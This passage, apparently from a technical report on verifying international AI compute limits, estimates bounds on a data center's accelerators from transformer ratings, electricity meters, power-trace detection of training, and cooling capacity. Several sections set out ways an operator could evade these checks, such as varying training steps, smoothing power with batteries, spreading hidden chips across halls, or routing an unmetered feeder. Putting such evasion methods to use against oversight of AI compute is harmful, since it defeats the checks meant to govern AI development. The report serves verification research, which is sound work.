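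The nameplate of a large transformer often lists three ratings, such as 60/80/100 MVA. The windings sit in oil, which carries their heat to external radiators. Up to 60 MVA, the oil and air circulate by themselves. One set of fans blowing on the radiators raises the rating to 80 MVA, and a second set raises it to 100. At a power factor of 0.95, this transformer delivers 57, 76 or 95 megawatts. A verifier who used only the first rating would set the limit far too low. An upper bound should use the highest rating and a power factor of 1, which gives 100 megawatts, even if the operator has not yet installed the fans.

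A substation transformer can carry more than its rated load. The rating assumes a normal service life at a standard air temperature, which in American practice is a daily average of 30 degrees Celsius. The paper insulation around the windings ages roughly twice as fast for every extra 6 or 7 degrees. Near freezing, a fan-cooled transformer can carry about a fifth more than its rating without extra wear. It can also carry a short peak above its rating at any time of year, because the oil takes hours to warm up. International engineering guidance for large transformers allows 1.5 times the rated current for about half an hour and 1.3 times in longer emergencies, provided temperatures stay within set limits.

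At 1.3 times their rating, the three transformers in the example could carry 390 MVA, but the main breakers would limit them to 359 MVA, so the bound on facility power becomes 359 megawatts. At 0.90 kilowatts per H100, the low figure from the previous section, that is enough for about 398,000 chips. The operator's own plan, 156 megawatts with the chips at rated power, would supply 89,500.

To use all 359 megawatts, the operator would have to run every transformer above its rating, with no spare if one failed. The expense would not deter the operator much, because a transformer of this size costs a few million dollars, while 100,000 H100s cost billions. The cooling plant is a more serious obstacle, since it would have to release more than twice the heat the operator planned for.

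### Why ratings exceed use

Spare equipment explains much of the gap in the example. Some sites go further and build two complete supply paths, each able to carry the whole load. Each path normally carries half, so their combined rating is twice the power the site is meant to use. An operator could connect extra servers to both paths and accept that some would shut down if one path failed. This might be tolerable for undeclared training, because a training program can restart from its last saved state.

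Operators also install transformer capacity at the start for buildings that will open years later, which often makes sense because transformers come in standard sizes and take a long time to arrive. The utility then energizes the site in stages as the buildings fill. Even a full building draws less power than its plan allows, because its servers rarely reach their rated power.

### The share of requested power that data centers use

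Texas publishes figures comparing the power data centers request with the power they end up using. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) has to forecast demand so that utilities can build enough lines, but it had come to distrust the forecasts utilities sent it. Between 2024 and 2025, utilities raised their forecast of data-center growth by 2030 from about 30 gigawatts to 78.

In *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes*, Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel (2025) compared earlier requests for power with the load that appeared. Data centers due to start between 2022 and 2024 drew 49.8 percent of the power they had requested. New large loads of all kinds started about 220 days late on average. ERCOT also examined projects supported only by an "officer letter", in which a utility executive vouches for a load that may not yet have a signed agreement. Of the load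 due from these projects in 2024, 55.4 percent was in service by February 2025. The presentation does not report how many data centers it covers or how widely they varied.

ERCOT turned these percentages into a discount. In the version for transmission planning that the state's Public Utility Commission approved in June 2025, contracted loads count in full, according to Haesler (2025), in *2025 RTP Load Update*. A data center with only an officer letter gets both reductions, so a request for 100 megawatts becomes

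100 MW × 0.554 × 0.498 = 27.6 MW

The discount lowered the forecast peak for 2031 from 218 gigawatts to between 150 and 156. S&P Global reported that one commissioner questioned ERCOT's arithmetic before the vote. Multiplying the two percentages may count part of the shortfall twice if the data-center figure already includes projects that had not started.

In 2026 ERCOT changed the method. The utilities' new data gave a forecast peak of 368 gigawatts for 2032, which ERCOT considered too high. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered the commission two corrections. One would have updated the historical discount using computing loads due to start by March 2026. The other would use results from Batch Zero, ERCOT's first joint study of all connection requests of 75 megawatts or more. The commission chose Batch Zero on June 18. According to ERCOT's June newsletter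 (2026), a sufficiently advanced project counts as "Base Load" under Batch Zero's rules and receives its full allocation. The new forecast is therefore based on whether projects are ready to be built, and no longer discounts them for power they may never use.

That forecast was due in August, but on August 3 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers seeking to connect, and ERCOT paused the classification. Preliminary totals in September showed 362 projects in Batch Zero requesting 191.8 gigawatts, about twice the state's record demand, according to KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026). ERCOT excluded another 373 projects and warned that the numbers would change. It plans to present the audit results in December.

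Connections that ERCOT has already approved are a better guide for a verifier, because the equipment mostly exists. By June 2026, ERCOT had approved large loads totaling 8,926 megawatts to start drawing power. In its operational overview for that month, ERCOT (2026) added up each site's monthly peak and got 3,966 megawatts, or 44 percent of the approved total. The share had been 53 percent in late 2025 (ERCOT, 2025), and it fell because approvals grew while use stayed flat. These figures cover cryptocurrency mines and factories as well as data centers. Brief shutdowns do not lower the monthly peaks.

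The unused 4,960 megawatts could run about 2.8 million H100s at rated power. ERCOT treats this headroom as capacity its customers could start using. In its June newsletter, it identified four groups of large loads that could together drop more than 3,200 megawatts in a single grid disturbance. None of the groups draws enough power to pose that risk today, but they could if all the approved loads ramped up fully.

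A verifier can't get a bound by halving a site's connection rating, because the percentages are averages over many sites and an operator with undeclared chips has a reason to use the whole connection. If the example site draws 44 percent of its 156 megawatts, it uses 69 megawatts, enough for about 39,000 H100s at rated power. The operator could run 50,000 more on the remaining 87 megawatts without breaching the agreement.

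### Who holds the documents

The utility has the most useful records: the interconnection agreement, the relay settings and the single-line diagram, which shows every transformer and breaker with its rating. The grid operator has the connection requests and the computer models of each load, and regulators have whatever the utilities must file. In February, ERCOT (2026) asked every utility in its region for information on future loads of medium size or larger, including expansions of existing loads.

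Texas now requires large loads to disclose more. Developers entering Batch Zero had to submit technical models and formal statements about their projects, and most also had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt, as Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports. For a 156-megawatt site that is $7.8 million, which discourages speculative requests. ERCOT can demand evidence for the statements and remove a project if any of them is materially false, according to Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*.

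The governor's audit added a survey of data centers requesting 25 megawatts or more. The survey covers electricity and water consumption, on-site power, cooling technology and ownership, which is most of what a verifier would ask about. KERA News reports that ERCOT is sending about 130 questions to 461 data centers. Individual answers will stay confidential, so an outside verifier would need an agreement with the state to see them.

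The coverage has gaps. Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) reports that the pause on new connections does not apply to data centers that are already approved and under construction, that generate their own power and need no grid connection, or that are in parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid. A site just under the 25-megawatt size threshold could also run about 14,000 H100s at rated power. With Rubin chips at the density Nvidia specifies, it could have the computing performance of about 88,000 H100s.

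Developers have resisted some disclosure requirements. While ERCOT was drafting the Batch Zero rules, *PGRR Comments* (2026) proposed that developers report similar connection requests only if they were in Texas. It also proposed removing a requirement to disclose how a project buys its power and limiting the commercially sensitive information ERCOT could request. A list of similar requests in other states would help a verifier separate real sites from duplicates.

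### What imagery of a substation shows

A verifier who has no documents can start with satellite images. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an analyst can find the main parts of an outdoor substation in images with a resolution of 50 centimeters or better. Transformers look like large boxes among steel frames and metal bars. Their presence distinguishes a substation from a switchyard, which routes power without changing its voltage. Images taken over time show when new transformers arrive.

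The number of transformers and their approximate size give a rough total rating. An overhead image won't show the nameplates, the relay settings, underground feeders or which units are spares. Some substations are indoors, especially in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates, and Epoch AI notes that Chinese substations often sit inside a rectangular building with cables coming out of it. An analyst may then see the incoming lines but be unable to count the transformers.

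xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how well the method can work when an analyst also has the utility's figures. In July 2024 the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, marked two substations on a satellite picture of the site, an existing one of 8 megawatts and a future one of 150. A picture from October 2025 shows a third, about the same size as the 150-megawatt one. The Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could also supply about 150 megawatts, which agrees with the utility's plan to deliver that much more to xAI.

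The utility had announced the plan in May 2025, so this was not a blind test. The estimate also depended on knowing the neighboring substation's rating, because the image alone could show only that the two substations were alike. In the same announcement, the utility gave the supply through the first new substation as 142 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists takes the 8-megawatt difference as a sign that imagery can't give exact figures. More likely, 142 megawatts is what remained of a 150-megawatt allowance after the old substation had supplied 8. If so, the comparison tested the estimate against a contract and did not establish what the transformers could carry. The total also excludes the gas turbines on the site.

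### A cheap but loose bound

Checking a substation takes far less money and time than counting chips. Commercial satellite images cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and an inspector on site could read every nameplate in a day.

The result also stays valid for some time. In recent years, buyers have often waited two years or more for a large transformer, and ERCOT says developers can now build large data centers faster than it can study and approve the transmission lines to serve them. But construction can be quick once the equipment is available. The substation the Memphis utility had marked as "future" in July 2024 was supplying 142 megawatts by May 2025. To catch such an addition before it carried power, a verifier would need new pictures every few months.

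This bound is loose because the example site's equipment allows more than four times as many H100s as the operator planned to run. An inspector could tighten the bound by disconnecting the third transformer and sealing its switches. The two remaining breakers would then limit the site to 239 megawatts, or about 265,000 H100s. Sealing the relays at a setting that trips the breakers above 156 megawatts would lower the bound to 173,000, though the operator could no longer adjust its own protection equipment. To tighten the bound further, the verifier has to measure how much power the site uses.

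## What the electricity meter shows

An electricity meter records how much power a site draws, whereas equipment ratings give only the maximum it could draw. Utilities already meter large customers carefully because they bill from the readings. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a site drawing a steady 100 megawatts pays about $4.3 million a month, so a 1 percent meter error would cost the site or the utility $43,000.

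### How utilities meter a large site

A household meter measures the supply voltage and current directly. That is impractical at 138 kilovolts and several hundred amperes, so utilities install instrument transformers, which produce small copies of the line's current and voltage. A current transformer might put out 5 amperes when the line carries 1,000, and a voltage transformer 115 volts when the line is at 138,000. The meter multiplies the two signals many times per cycle of the alternating current and sums the results to calculate energy.

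The utility then multiplies the reading by both ratios, in this case 200 and 1,200, so each kilowatt-hour on the meter represents 240 megawatt-hours at the site. A wrong ratio in the records would cause a larger error than an imprecise meter. If the current transformer's real ratio were 1,200 to 5 but the records listed 1,000 to 5, a site drawing 100 megawatts would appear to draw 83. The missing 17 megawatts could run about 9,600 H100s at rated power.

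A meter's accuracy class is the largest percentage error it may have under standard test conditions. NEMA's *American National Standard for Electricity Meters* (2015) sets requirements for classes 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and manufacturers and utilities use it to test billing meters, according to Shepard's *NEMA Publishes Revised ANSI Standard for Electricity Meters* (2017). A 2024 standard has since revised it, according to a later update to Kelechava's *ANSI C12.20-2015* (2017).

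These classes cover only the meter. Instrument transformers for billing commonly add as much as 0.3 percent error each at full current, and a current transformer's error can double at a tenth of its rated current. A class 0.2 meter with two such transformers could therefore be off by 0.8 percent at full current if all the errors went in the same direction.

### Peak power and monthly energy

Large customers usually pay for peak power as well as energy. The utility averages their power over short periods called demand intervals, commonly 15 minutes in the United States, and bases part of the bill on the highest average in the month.

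Suppose a site uses 50,400 megawatt-hours in a 30-day month and its highest 15-minute average is 91 megawatts. At 0.90 kilowatts of facility power per H100, the low figure for capped chips, at most about 101,000 H100s can have run together for a whole 15-minute interval. The month's energy use averages 70 megawatts, which is enough for at most 56 million chip-hours, the equivalent of about 78,000 H100s running continuously. Multiplying those chip-hours by the chips' maximum speed gives an upper limit on the month's operations.

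The peak reading is itself an average over a 15-minute interval, so chips that ran for only 5 minutes of it would add a third of their power to the reading. The site's transformers and breakers limit the size of such a burst, and a verifier with its own meter can choose a shorter interval.

### Subtracting the declared chips

In power accounting, the difference between the reading and the predicted draw of the declared equipment limits what else could be running:

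*U* ≤ (*M* − *D*) / *p*

*U* is the number of undeclared accelerators, *M* is the metered facility power, *D* is the predicted draw of everything declared, and *p* is the lowest facility power at which an undeclared accelerator would be worth running. An upper bound on *U* requires the highest value of *M* within its error range and the lowest value of *D* within its own.

If a site declares 50,000 H100s and draws 87 megawatts, the declared chips account for the whole reading at their rated 1.74 kilowatts each. But the most power-hungry training run that Newkirk and colleagues measured implies only 1.33 kilowatts per chip, or 66.5 megawatts for all the declared chips. The other 20.5 megawatts could run about 15,400 undeclared H100s doing the same work, and a verifier who predicted the site's power draw from the data sheet would miss them all.

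Predicting too low a draw causes the opposite problem. Suppose the site is honest and draws 66.5 megawatts. A verifier who knows only that the chips are training something must allow for the lightest run in those measurements, at which the declared chips would draw only about 39 megawatts. That leaves 27 megawatts unexplained, so the verifier can't rule out 20,000 undeclared H100s training at 1.33 kilowatts each. For a useful result, the verifier needs to know what the declared chips were doing as well as how many there are.

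### The error budget

If the errors in the reading and the prediction are independent, they combine as

Δ*U* = √(Δ*M*² + Δ*D*²) / *p*

where Δ stands for the uncertainty in each quantity. The table gives the effect of several errors at a site drawing 100 megawatts, which is enough for about 57,000 H100s at rated power.

| Source of error | Power | H100s at 1.74 kW | H100s at 0.90 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
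| Class 0.2 meter | 0.2 MW | 115 | 220 |
| Same meter with instrument transformers, worst case | 0.8 MW | 460 | 890 |
| PUE wrong by 0.01 | 0.8 MW | 480 | 930 |
| Predicted draw wrong by 5 percent | 5 MW | 2,900 | 5,600 |

With a meter error of 0.2 megawatts and a prediction error of 5 megawatts, the combined uncertainty is 5.004 megawatts. A perfect meter would reduce that by only 0.004 megawatts, so a verifier should focus on improving the prediction.

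A verifier who has to rely on the chips' own power sensors would be optimistic to assume an error of 5 percent. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites Nvidia documentation for an error of about ±5 percent in those readings, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that the documented figure applies to two much older generations of Nvidia chips. They found no published accuracy figure for the energy counter on the A100, the model before the H100, and adopted 5 percent as a working assumption.

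Errors that differ randomly from chip to chip nearly cancel out in a large total. If each of 57,000 chips had an independent error of 5 percent, the total would be off by only about 0.02 percent, or 12 H100s. Errors the chips share, such as a wrong assumption about the workload, the cooling or the rest of the server, are more serious because adding chips doesn't reduce the percentage error they cause.

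Pilz and colleagues multiplied the rated power of every type of chip by 2.03 to cover the surrounding hardware. Epoch AI's factor for a GB200 rack is 1.74, so using 2.03 would overestimate the power of a site full of GB200s by about 17 percent. Pilz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between their estimates and the power that owners reported. That is good enough for a survey of systems of very different sizes, but a correlation can be that high even when every estimate is off by the same factor.

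A site meter is also too imprecise to detect the smallest clusters that some proposals would regulate. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* covers any cluster with more computing performance than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s need about 28 kilowatts of facility power, while a class 0.2 meter at a site drawing 100 megawatts can be off by 200 kilowatts.

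### Mixed chips and mixed loads

The predicted power draw is less certain in the two difficult cases Scher and Thiergart raise: a site that mixes generations of chips, and a site that runs AI alongside other computing.

When a site has several generations of chips, many different mixes of chips and workloads can use the same total electricity. An operator could replace 10,000 H100s with about 7,000 GB200s without changing the site's rated power, and by Meta's projection the new chips would do about 1.7 times as much computing. The predicted draw also depends on which chips were busy. Separate meters help if each hall contains one type of chip, because the verifier can then compare each reading with a single prediction. Someone still has to check which type is in each hall, since a meter can't identify it.

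Ordinary servers add a load that changes with their users' demand. If they draw 30 megawatts and the verifier can predict that only to within 20 percent, the error is 6 megawatts, enough to run about 3,400 H100s. Metering their hall separately removes most of this error from the account of the AI halls. But an operator could then hide accelerators among the ordinary servers, where their power would be counted as ordinary load. The verifier would have to inspect that hall or treat its entire reading as power that could run undeclared chips.

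Scher and Thiergart give another reason for keeping AI and other computing apart. In an emergency, the parties might want to show that a data center's AI chips are off by disconnecting the whole building, which would also shut down any important services running there.

Metering each hall or rack separately also lets the verifier compare them with each other. Ten halls with the same equipment and declared work should draw nearly the same power, even if the verifier's prediction for all of them is wrong. If one 10-megawatt hall drew 3 percent more than the rest, the excess would be 300 kilowatts, enough for about 170 H100s. An operator could hide undeclared chips from this comparison by spreading them evenly across the halls, but the site's total power draw would still rise.

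Baker and colleagues explain that finer metering takes more work, because measuring each chip's power precisely could mean altering the server to put a device between the chip and its power supply. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that the world had a few million high-performance AI chips, and that producing sensors for them might take many months or a couple of years.

### From energy to operations

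An agreement may limit the amount of computing in a training run instead of the number of chips. A United States executive order, for example, temporarily required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The site that used 50,400 megawatt-hours in a month shows how well an electricity meter could check such a limit. An H100 at its rated power and peak speed performs one eight-bit operation for every 0.87 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) of facility energy. At that rate, the month's electricity would be enough for 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations. But training commonly achieves around half the peak speed, which would bring the total to just over 10²⁶, and a less efficient program would fall below the threshold.

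One way to avoid estimating the chips' energy efficiency is to count chip-hours and compare them with the number the declared work needed. Baker and colleagues calculate that number as

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization)

The declared operations exclude repeats. The verifier assumes a high utilization so that an operator can't gain by running more efficiently than expected. Suppose an operator declares a training run of 10²⁵ eight-bit operations on H100s and the meters show 4 million chip-hours. At 50 percent utilization, the run would have needed 2.8 million. The remaining 1.2 million chip-hours equal about 1,700 H100s running for 30 days. However, an honest operator who achieved only 35 percent utilization would also have used 4 million. Baker and colleagues suggest the verifier could assume the best utilization achieved in practice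 and give the operator technical help to reach it.

The other approach estimates operations from the chips' power and efficiency, using the formula in the first section. The result includes repeated operations, so the parties would also have to agree on how many repeats to allow. This is easier for inference, where programs normally don't repeat operations.

The efficiency is still hard to determine because it depends on conditions that power readings don't measure. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, for example, throughput varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day because the surrounding temperature changed. Baker and colleagues think the error could be small for a known workload on a known chip, but a verifier may only be able to narrow the workload down to a list of those that would explain the reading.

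Even with a correct list, an operator can under-report its work. In an example from Baker and colleagues, one server can do either 100 operations of task A or 200 of task B, and a second server can do either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator could run B on the first server and A on the second, completing 200 operations of each, but declare the opposite assignment and only 100 of each. The verifier can prevent this by accepting only declarations that assign tasks to servers efficiently.

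### How much hidden work a power reading allows

Kimpson and colleagues put numbers on the problem by asking how much extra work a chip could do without using more energy than its declared work could explain. They divide the measured energy *E* into three parts:

*E* = *r*ᵈ*C*ᵈ + *r*ʰ*C*ʰ + *E*₀

*C*ᵈ and *C*ʰ are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, *r*ᵈ and *r*ʰ are the energy each kind takes per operation, and *E*₀ is the energy the chip uses for everything else. The verifier knows *E* and, by assumption, *C*ᵈ. To avoid accusing an honest operator, it must accept any total up to the most the declared work could have used. If the declared work used less, the operator can spend the difference on hidden work:

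*C*ʰ ≤ [(*r*ᵈ₊ − *r*ᵈ₋) *C*ᵈ + Δ*E*₀] / *r*ʰ₋

Plus and minus signs mark the highest and lowest credible values, and Δ*E*₀ is the uncertainty in the remaining energy. The hidden operations must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free on the chip, so the bound is the smaller of the energy and time limits.

In tests on an A100, matrix multiplications used between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules per operation, a factor of almost 25. The number format alone accounted for a factor of 13.5, and the values being multiplied accounted for a factor of nearly 2. The data's location in memory changed the energy by only about 4 percent, but it would probably matter more for programs that fetch data more often. If the verifier can confirm that the declared work used sixteen-bit numbers, the range narrows to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules.

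Even with that knowledge, the upper bound on hidden work is 1.16 times the most work the chip could have done in the declared format over the same period. This ratio can exceed 1 because the A100 performs eight-bit operations twice as fast as sixteen-bit ones. In this worst case, the chip spends 42 percent of its time on declared work and 58 percent on hidden eight-bit work.

The bound assumes that every quantity favors the operator at once, which may be physically impossible. The researchers therefore also built pairs of runs that used the same energy, one honest and one with extra work. They hid up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity this way, so the most an operator could hide on this chip is between 0.41 and the bound of 1.16.

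More knowledge, or stronger assumptions, would lower the bound. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Upper bound on hidden work (1 = the chip's full declared-format capacity) |
|---|---|
| Energy used and number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
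| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as a tested language-model layer | 0.071 |
| The chip was working throughout, so it never drew as little as a cold one | 0.059 |

A verifier can't yet get the result in the second row, because a power meter doesn't measure the chip's clock speed and Kimpson and colleagues know of no other way to observe it that would work today. Without the clock speed, rerunning the work only lowers the bound to about 1. The rerun also has to use similar hardware. The researchers found that measurements across four A100s agreed to within 2 or 3 percent, but they did not compare different chip models.

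The large drop in the third row comes from restricting what the hidden work could be. The operations that used the least energy in the experiments multiplied zeros, which is useless. The language-model layer processed real text and used about five times as much energy per operation, though this ratio may differ for other useful work. If the hidden work had to use sixteen-bit numbers, as Kimpson and colleagues expect for training a frontier model, the bound after rerunning the declared work would be 0.23. This figure also assumes multiplication by zeros, so an operator could probably hide less real training than that.

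All these measurements come from the built-in energy counter on one model of chip. An external meter would add its own error and would include cooling and conversion losses. Kimpson and colleagues do not extend their bound to a whole site, where an operator can choose how to divide the declared work among thousands of chips. The bound also covers only hidden work on declared chips. Undeclared accelerators on the same supply could do hidden work without needing free time on the declared chips, though they would add their own idle power.

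### Detecting the rhythm of training

Total energy leaves out second-to-second changes in power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, by the same three researchers, tests whether those changes can reveal training at a site that has declared only inference.

The study simulates power traces in which the chips draw high power for 55 to 80 percent of each training step, which lasts about one second, and about 30 percent less for the rest. Power also fluctuates during inference, but not at regular intervals. The simulation adds a constant load and some smaller training jobs, averages and samples the total as a real meter would, and then adds measurement noise.

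The steps of a real training run vary in length, because each step waits for the slowest chip and hardware speed drifts. The detection program therefore divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strong each frequency is in each piece. It then looks for a strong frequency that changes only gradually from one piece to the next. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, this method found at least 96 percent of training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of the periods without a large training run. A simpler test for a fixed frequency found 98 percent of runs when the rhythm was steady but only 23 percent when it drifted moderately.

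The meter has to take at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading per second, the detection rate fell to 33 percent, so a utility's 15-minute records can't be used for detection.

An operator can try to hide the rhythm by making the steps irregular or mixing in other work. Of the eight strategies in the study, only large variation in the amount of work per step often evaded detection. The strongest form of this strategy hid training in 73 percent of five-minute periods. Over a full day, a test that combined the evidence still detected 87 percent of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent. In an experiment with a 30-million-parameter model, training with this form needed 93 percent more computing to reach the same result. Nobody has tested whether the increase is as large for frontier models.

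Batteries or other energy storage between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm without slowing the training. Some sites may install storage anyway, because rapid power swings cause trouble for the grid. The verifier could then place a meter between the storage and the chips. The verifier could also mistake other activity for training, since some inference jobs and power controllers produce a similar rhythm. And a site that declares a small training run would show the rhythm legitimately, so the verifier would have to work out how large the run was, which is hard to do from energy measurements.

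### Comparing the current with recorded work

A verifier can also record a chip's current during permitted work and later check for departures from that pattern. Kimpson (2026) tested this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using a current probe clamped to the supply cable of a single Nvidia H200. He collected 23.4 hours of data and fitted a statistical model only to idle periods and inference, not to training workloads.

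The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In continuous use, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. These results are much stronger than those for hidden computation, but the task was easier because the model only had to detect unfamiliar work, not measure how much there was.

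The method depends on complete and accurate recordings. In one test, Kimpson left idle periods and part of the inference work out of the fitted model but included idle periods when setting the alarm threshold. This raised the threshold so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. The monitor also raised no alarms on the declared inference and idle work, so the verifier would have had no sign that it was failing. Training during the recordings could cause the same silent failure. A verifier can catch some of these failures by running a known training program and checking that the monitor reacts, but Kimpson found one case of corrupted recordings that this check missed.

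Covering a 100-megawatt site this way would take a probe on each of about 57,000 H100s. The experiment used a small model on one chip, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on a meter that measures the combined power draw of many chips.

### Who controls the meter

The utility normally owns a customer's billing meter and closes it with numbered seals that break if someone opens the cover. This protects the utility against tampering by the customer, but it protects a foreign verifier less if the host state controls the utility, because the utility could replace a seal or change a transformer ratio in its records.

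*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* assumes that the verifier chooses, installs and owns the meter, and that any tampering leaves visible traces. At an existing site, the verifier could clamp a sensor around an incoming cable. Seals have to cover the instrument transformers and their wiring as well as the meter, because interference with any of them would change the reading. Inspectors could check the transformers' ratios by comparing the installed equipment with a portable reference meter.

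The host has reason to distrust the verifier's equipment too. Kimpson and colleagues cite studies in which electrical and magnetic signals from chips revealed the structure of the AI models running on them. Fifteen-minute averages would reveal much less than the half-second readings needed to detect training, so the two sides would have to agree on how much detail to record. Baker and colleagues propose following the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Its inspectors can read a device's records on site, under the owner's supervision, without transmitting them. The owner could also open a random sample of the devices to check that they do only what was agreed.

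### Looking for a bypass

Even an accurate, sealed meter doesn't measure power that enters by another route. In the substation example from the previous section, one 34.5-kilovolt feeder can carry about 36 megawatts, roughly 180 times the error of a class 0.2 meter at a 100-megawatt site. If that feeder bypassed the meter, it could supply more than 20,000 H100s at rated power. Baker and colleagues therefore call for inspections to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators.

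Inspectors can use the site's electrical diagram to follow every conductor from the incoming lines to the halls, then compare the main meter's reading with the sum of the feeder meters' readings. The sum should be slightly lower, because the transformers between the main meter and the feeder meters lose roughly half a percent of the power. If the sum is higher, power is entering below the main meter. If the sum is too low, an unmetered branch may be drawing power before the feeders. At a 100-megawatt site with about half a megawatt of combined error, inspectors could miss a branch supplying fewer than about 290 H100s at rated power.

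The comparison can't reveal a separate line that feeds undeclared chips, because that line bypasses both sets of meters. To look for one, the inspectors would have to examine where cables enter the buildings, or check whether the site releases more heat than the metered electricity explains.

The verifier could also ask the operator to disconnect one hall at its metered breakers and lock off the generators. Once the backup batteries run down, any server still running must have another source of power. The operator would lose some working time. The test shows only how the hall was wired that day, so the verifier would have to repeat it or keep cameras on the cable entrances.

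## How much heat a site can release

Servers give off the same amount of heat whether their power comes through the utility's meter, over an unmetered line, or from the site's own generators. A limit on heat therefore also covers power that the meter doesn't record.

A site's heat-rejection capacity is the most heat per unit of time that its cooling plant can release to air or water. It limits the number of accelerators as follows:

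*N* ≤ *H* / (*k* × *q*)

*H* is the heat-rejection capacity, and *q* is the IT power of one accelerator, including its share of servers, switches and storage. *k* is the cooling overhead, the heat the plant must remove per watt of IT power. It is slightly above 1 because power supplies and lighting also warm the building. For an H100, *q* is 1.45 kilowatts at rated power, or 0.83 kilowatts with the 500-watt cap and low server overhead used earlier for an upper bound.

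An operator can't exceed a site's heat limit for long. A modern AI rack draws more than 100 kilowatts, and if its coolant stops flowing, the chips overheat within minutes and slow down or shut off.

### Towers, chillers and dry coolers

Most new AI servers use liquid to cool the chips and fans to cool the other parts, so their fans use less power than those in air-cooled servers. Operators count server fans as IT load, so liquid cooling can raise PUE while reducing total electricity use, as SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* points out. A high PUE is therefore weak evidence that each chip needs a lot of power.

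The building's water circuit carries the heat outdoors. In a cooling tower, pumps spray the water over stacked plastic sheets while a fan pulls air through them. About 1 percent of the water evaporates on each pass and takes heat from the rest, which returns to the building. In a dry cooler, as in a car radiator, the water stays inside finned tubes and fans blow air across them. A dry cooler loses no water, but it can't cool the water below the air temperature. An air-cooled chiller is a refrigeration machine with fans on top. Its compressors use electricity to move heat from the water to hotter coils, so it can supply cold water on a hot day.

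Hot weather lowers the capacity of all three. Towers also lose capacity in humid air, because less water evaporates. A tower can cool water only to a few degrees above the wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. When the air is at 35 degrees Celsius, the wet-bulb temperature is around 20 degrees in a desert and 30 on a humid coast.

In cool weather, a cooling plant sized for the hottest days can release more heat than its rating. A dry cooler releases heat roughly in proportion to how much hotter the incoming water is than the air. If the water arrives at 50°C, the difference is 15 degrees when the air is at 35°C and 45 degrees when it is at 5°C, so the cooler can release about three times as much heat in winter. A chiller gains less because its compressors also limit its capacity. A year-round upper bound must use the cold-weather capacity, which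 for dry coolers may be so high that the electrical equipment becomes the tighter limit.

### Estimating capacity from imagery

Cooling equipment is useful to outside analysts because it is large and usually outdoors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) identifies it as the feature that makes large AI sites discoverable. Small sites are harder to recognize because, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts.

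The analyst first identifies the type of equipment. From above, cooling towers look like rectangular blocks with a row of large round fan openings. Air-cooled chillers look like shipping containers with a grid of small fans. The Federation of American Scientists says these fans are generally distinct only in images with a resolution better than 30 centimeters. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors and don't appear in satellite images, but they pass their heat to cooling towers outside.

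The analyst then counts the units and their fans and measures the fans' diameter and the floor area of each unit. To convert these features into megawatts, Epoch AI fitted a regression, a statistical formula that predicts one quantity from others, to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It uses one regression for air-cooled chillers and another for towers. The last step is

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

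The cooling overhead depends on how the plant works. SemiAnalysis estimates that cooling uses 60 to 80 percent of a data center's non-IT electricity. At the 156-megawatt example site, 26 megawatts go to non-IT uses, so between 5 and 10 megawatts become heat in power supplies, lights and similar equipment. If all of that heat enters the cooling system, the overhead for 130 megawatts of IT power is between 1.04 and 1.08. Towers that serve chillers also release the compressors' heat, which can raise the overhead to about 1.25. An upper bound should use 1, in case the operator finds another way to remove the extra heat.

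### Google Omaha

One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document lists the towers' nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute is one cooling tower ton, which equals 4,396 watts, so the permit figure converts to

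144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

The two results differ by less than 1 percent. The permit gives a flow of water, which the convention converts to heat by assuming that the towers cool the water by 10 degrees Fahrenheit, or 5.6 degrees Celsius. If the water came back from the chips hotter and the towers cooled it by 10 degrees Celsius, the same flow would carry about 380 megawatts. The agreement therefore supports the model's estimate of the towers' nominal size, but it doesn't establish the most heat they could release.

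The figure is also hard to reconcile with the 79 megawatts of IT power that Epoch AI gives for each Omaha building, which is little more than a third of what those seven towers could cool. Spare towers could account for part of the difference, but the rest is unexplained. A verifier setting an upper bound would have to use the higher figure, 210.5 megawatts, until the operator explained what the extra capacity was for.

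### How accurate the estimates are

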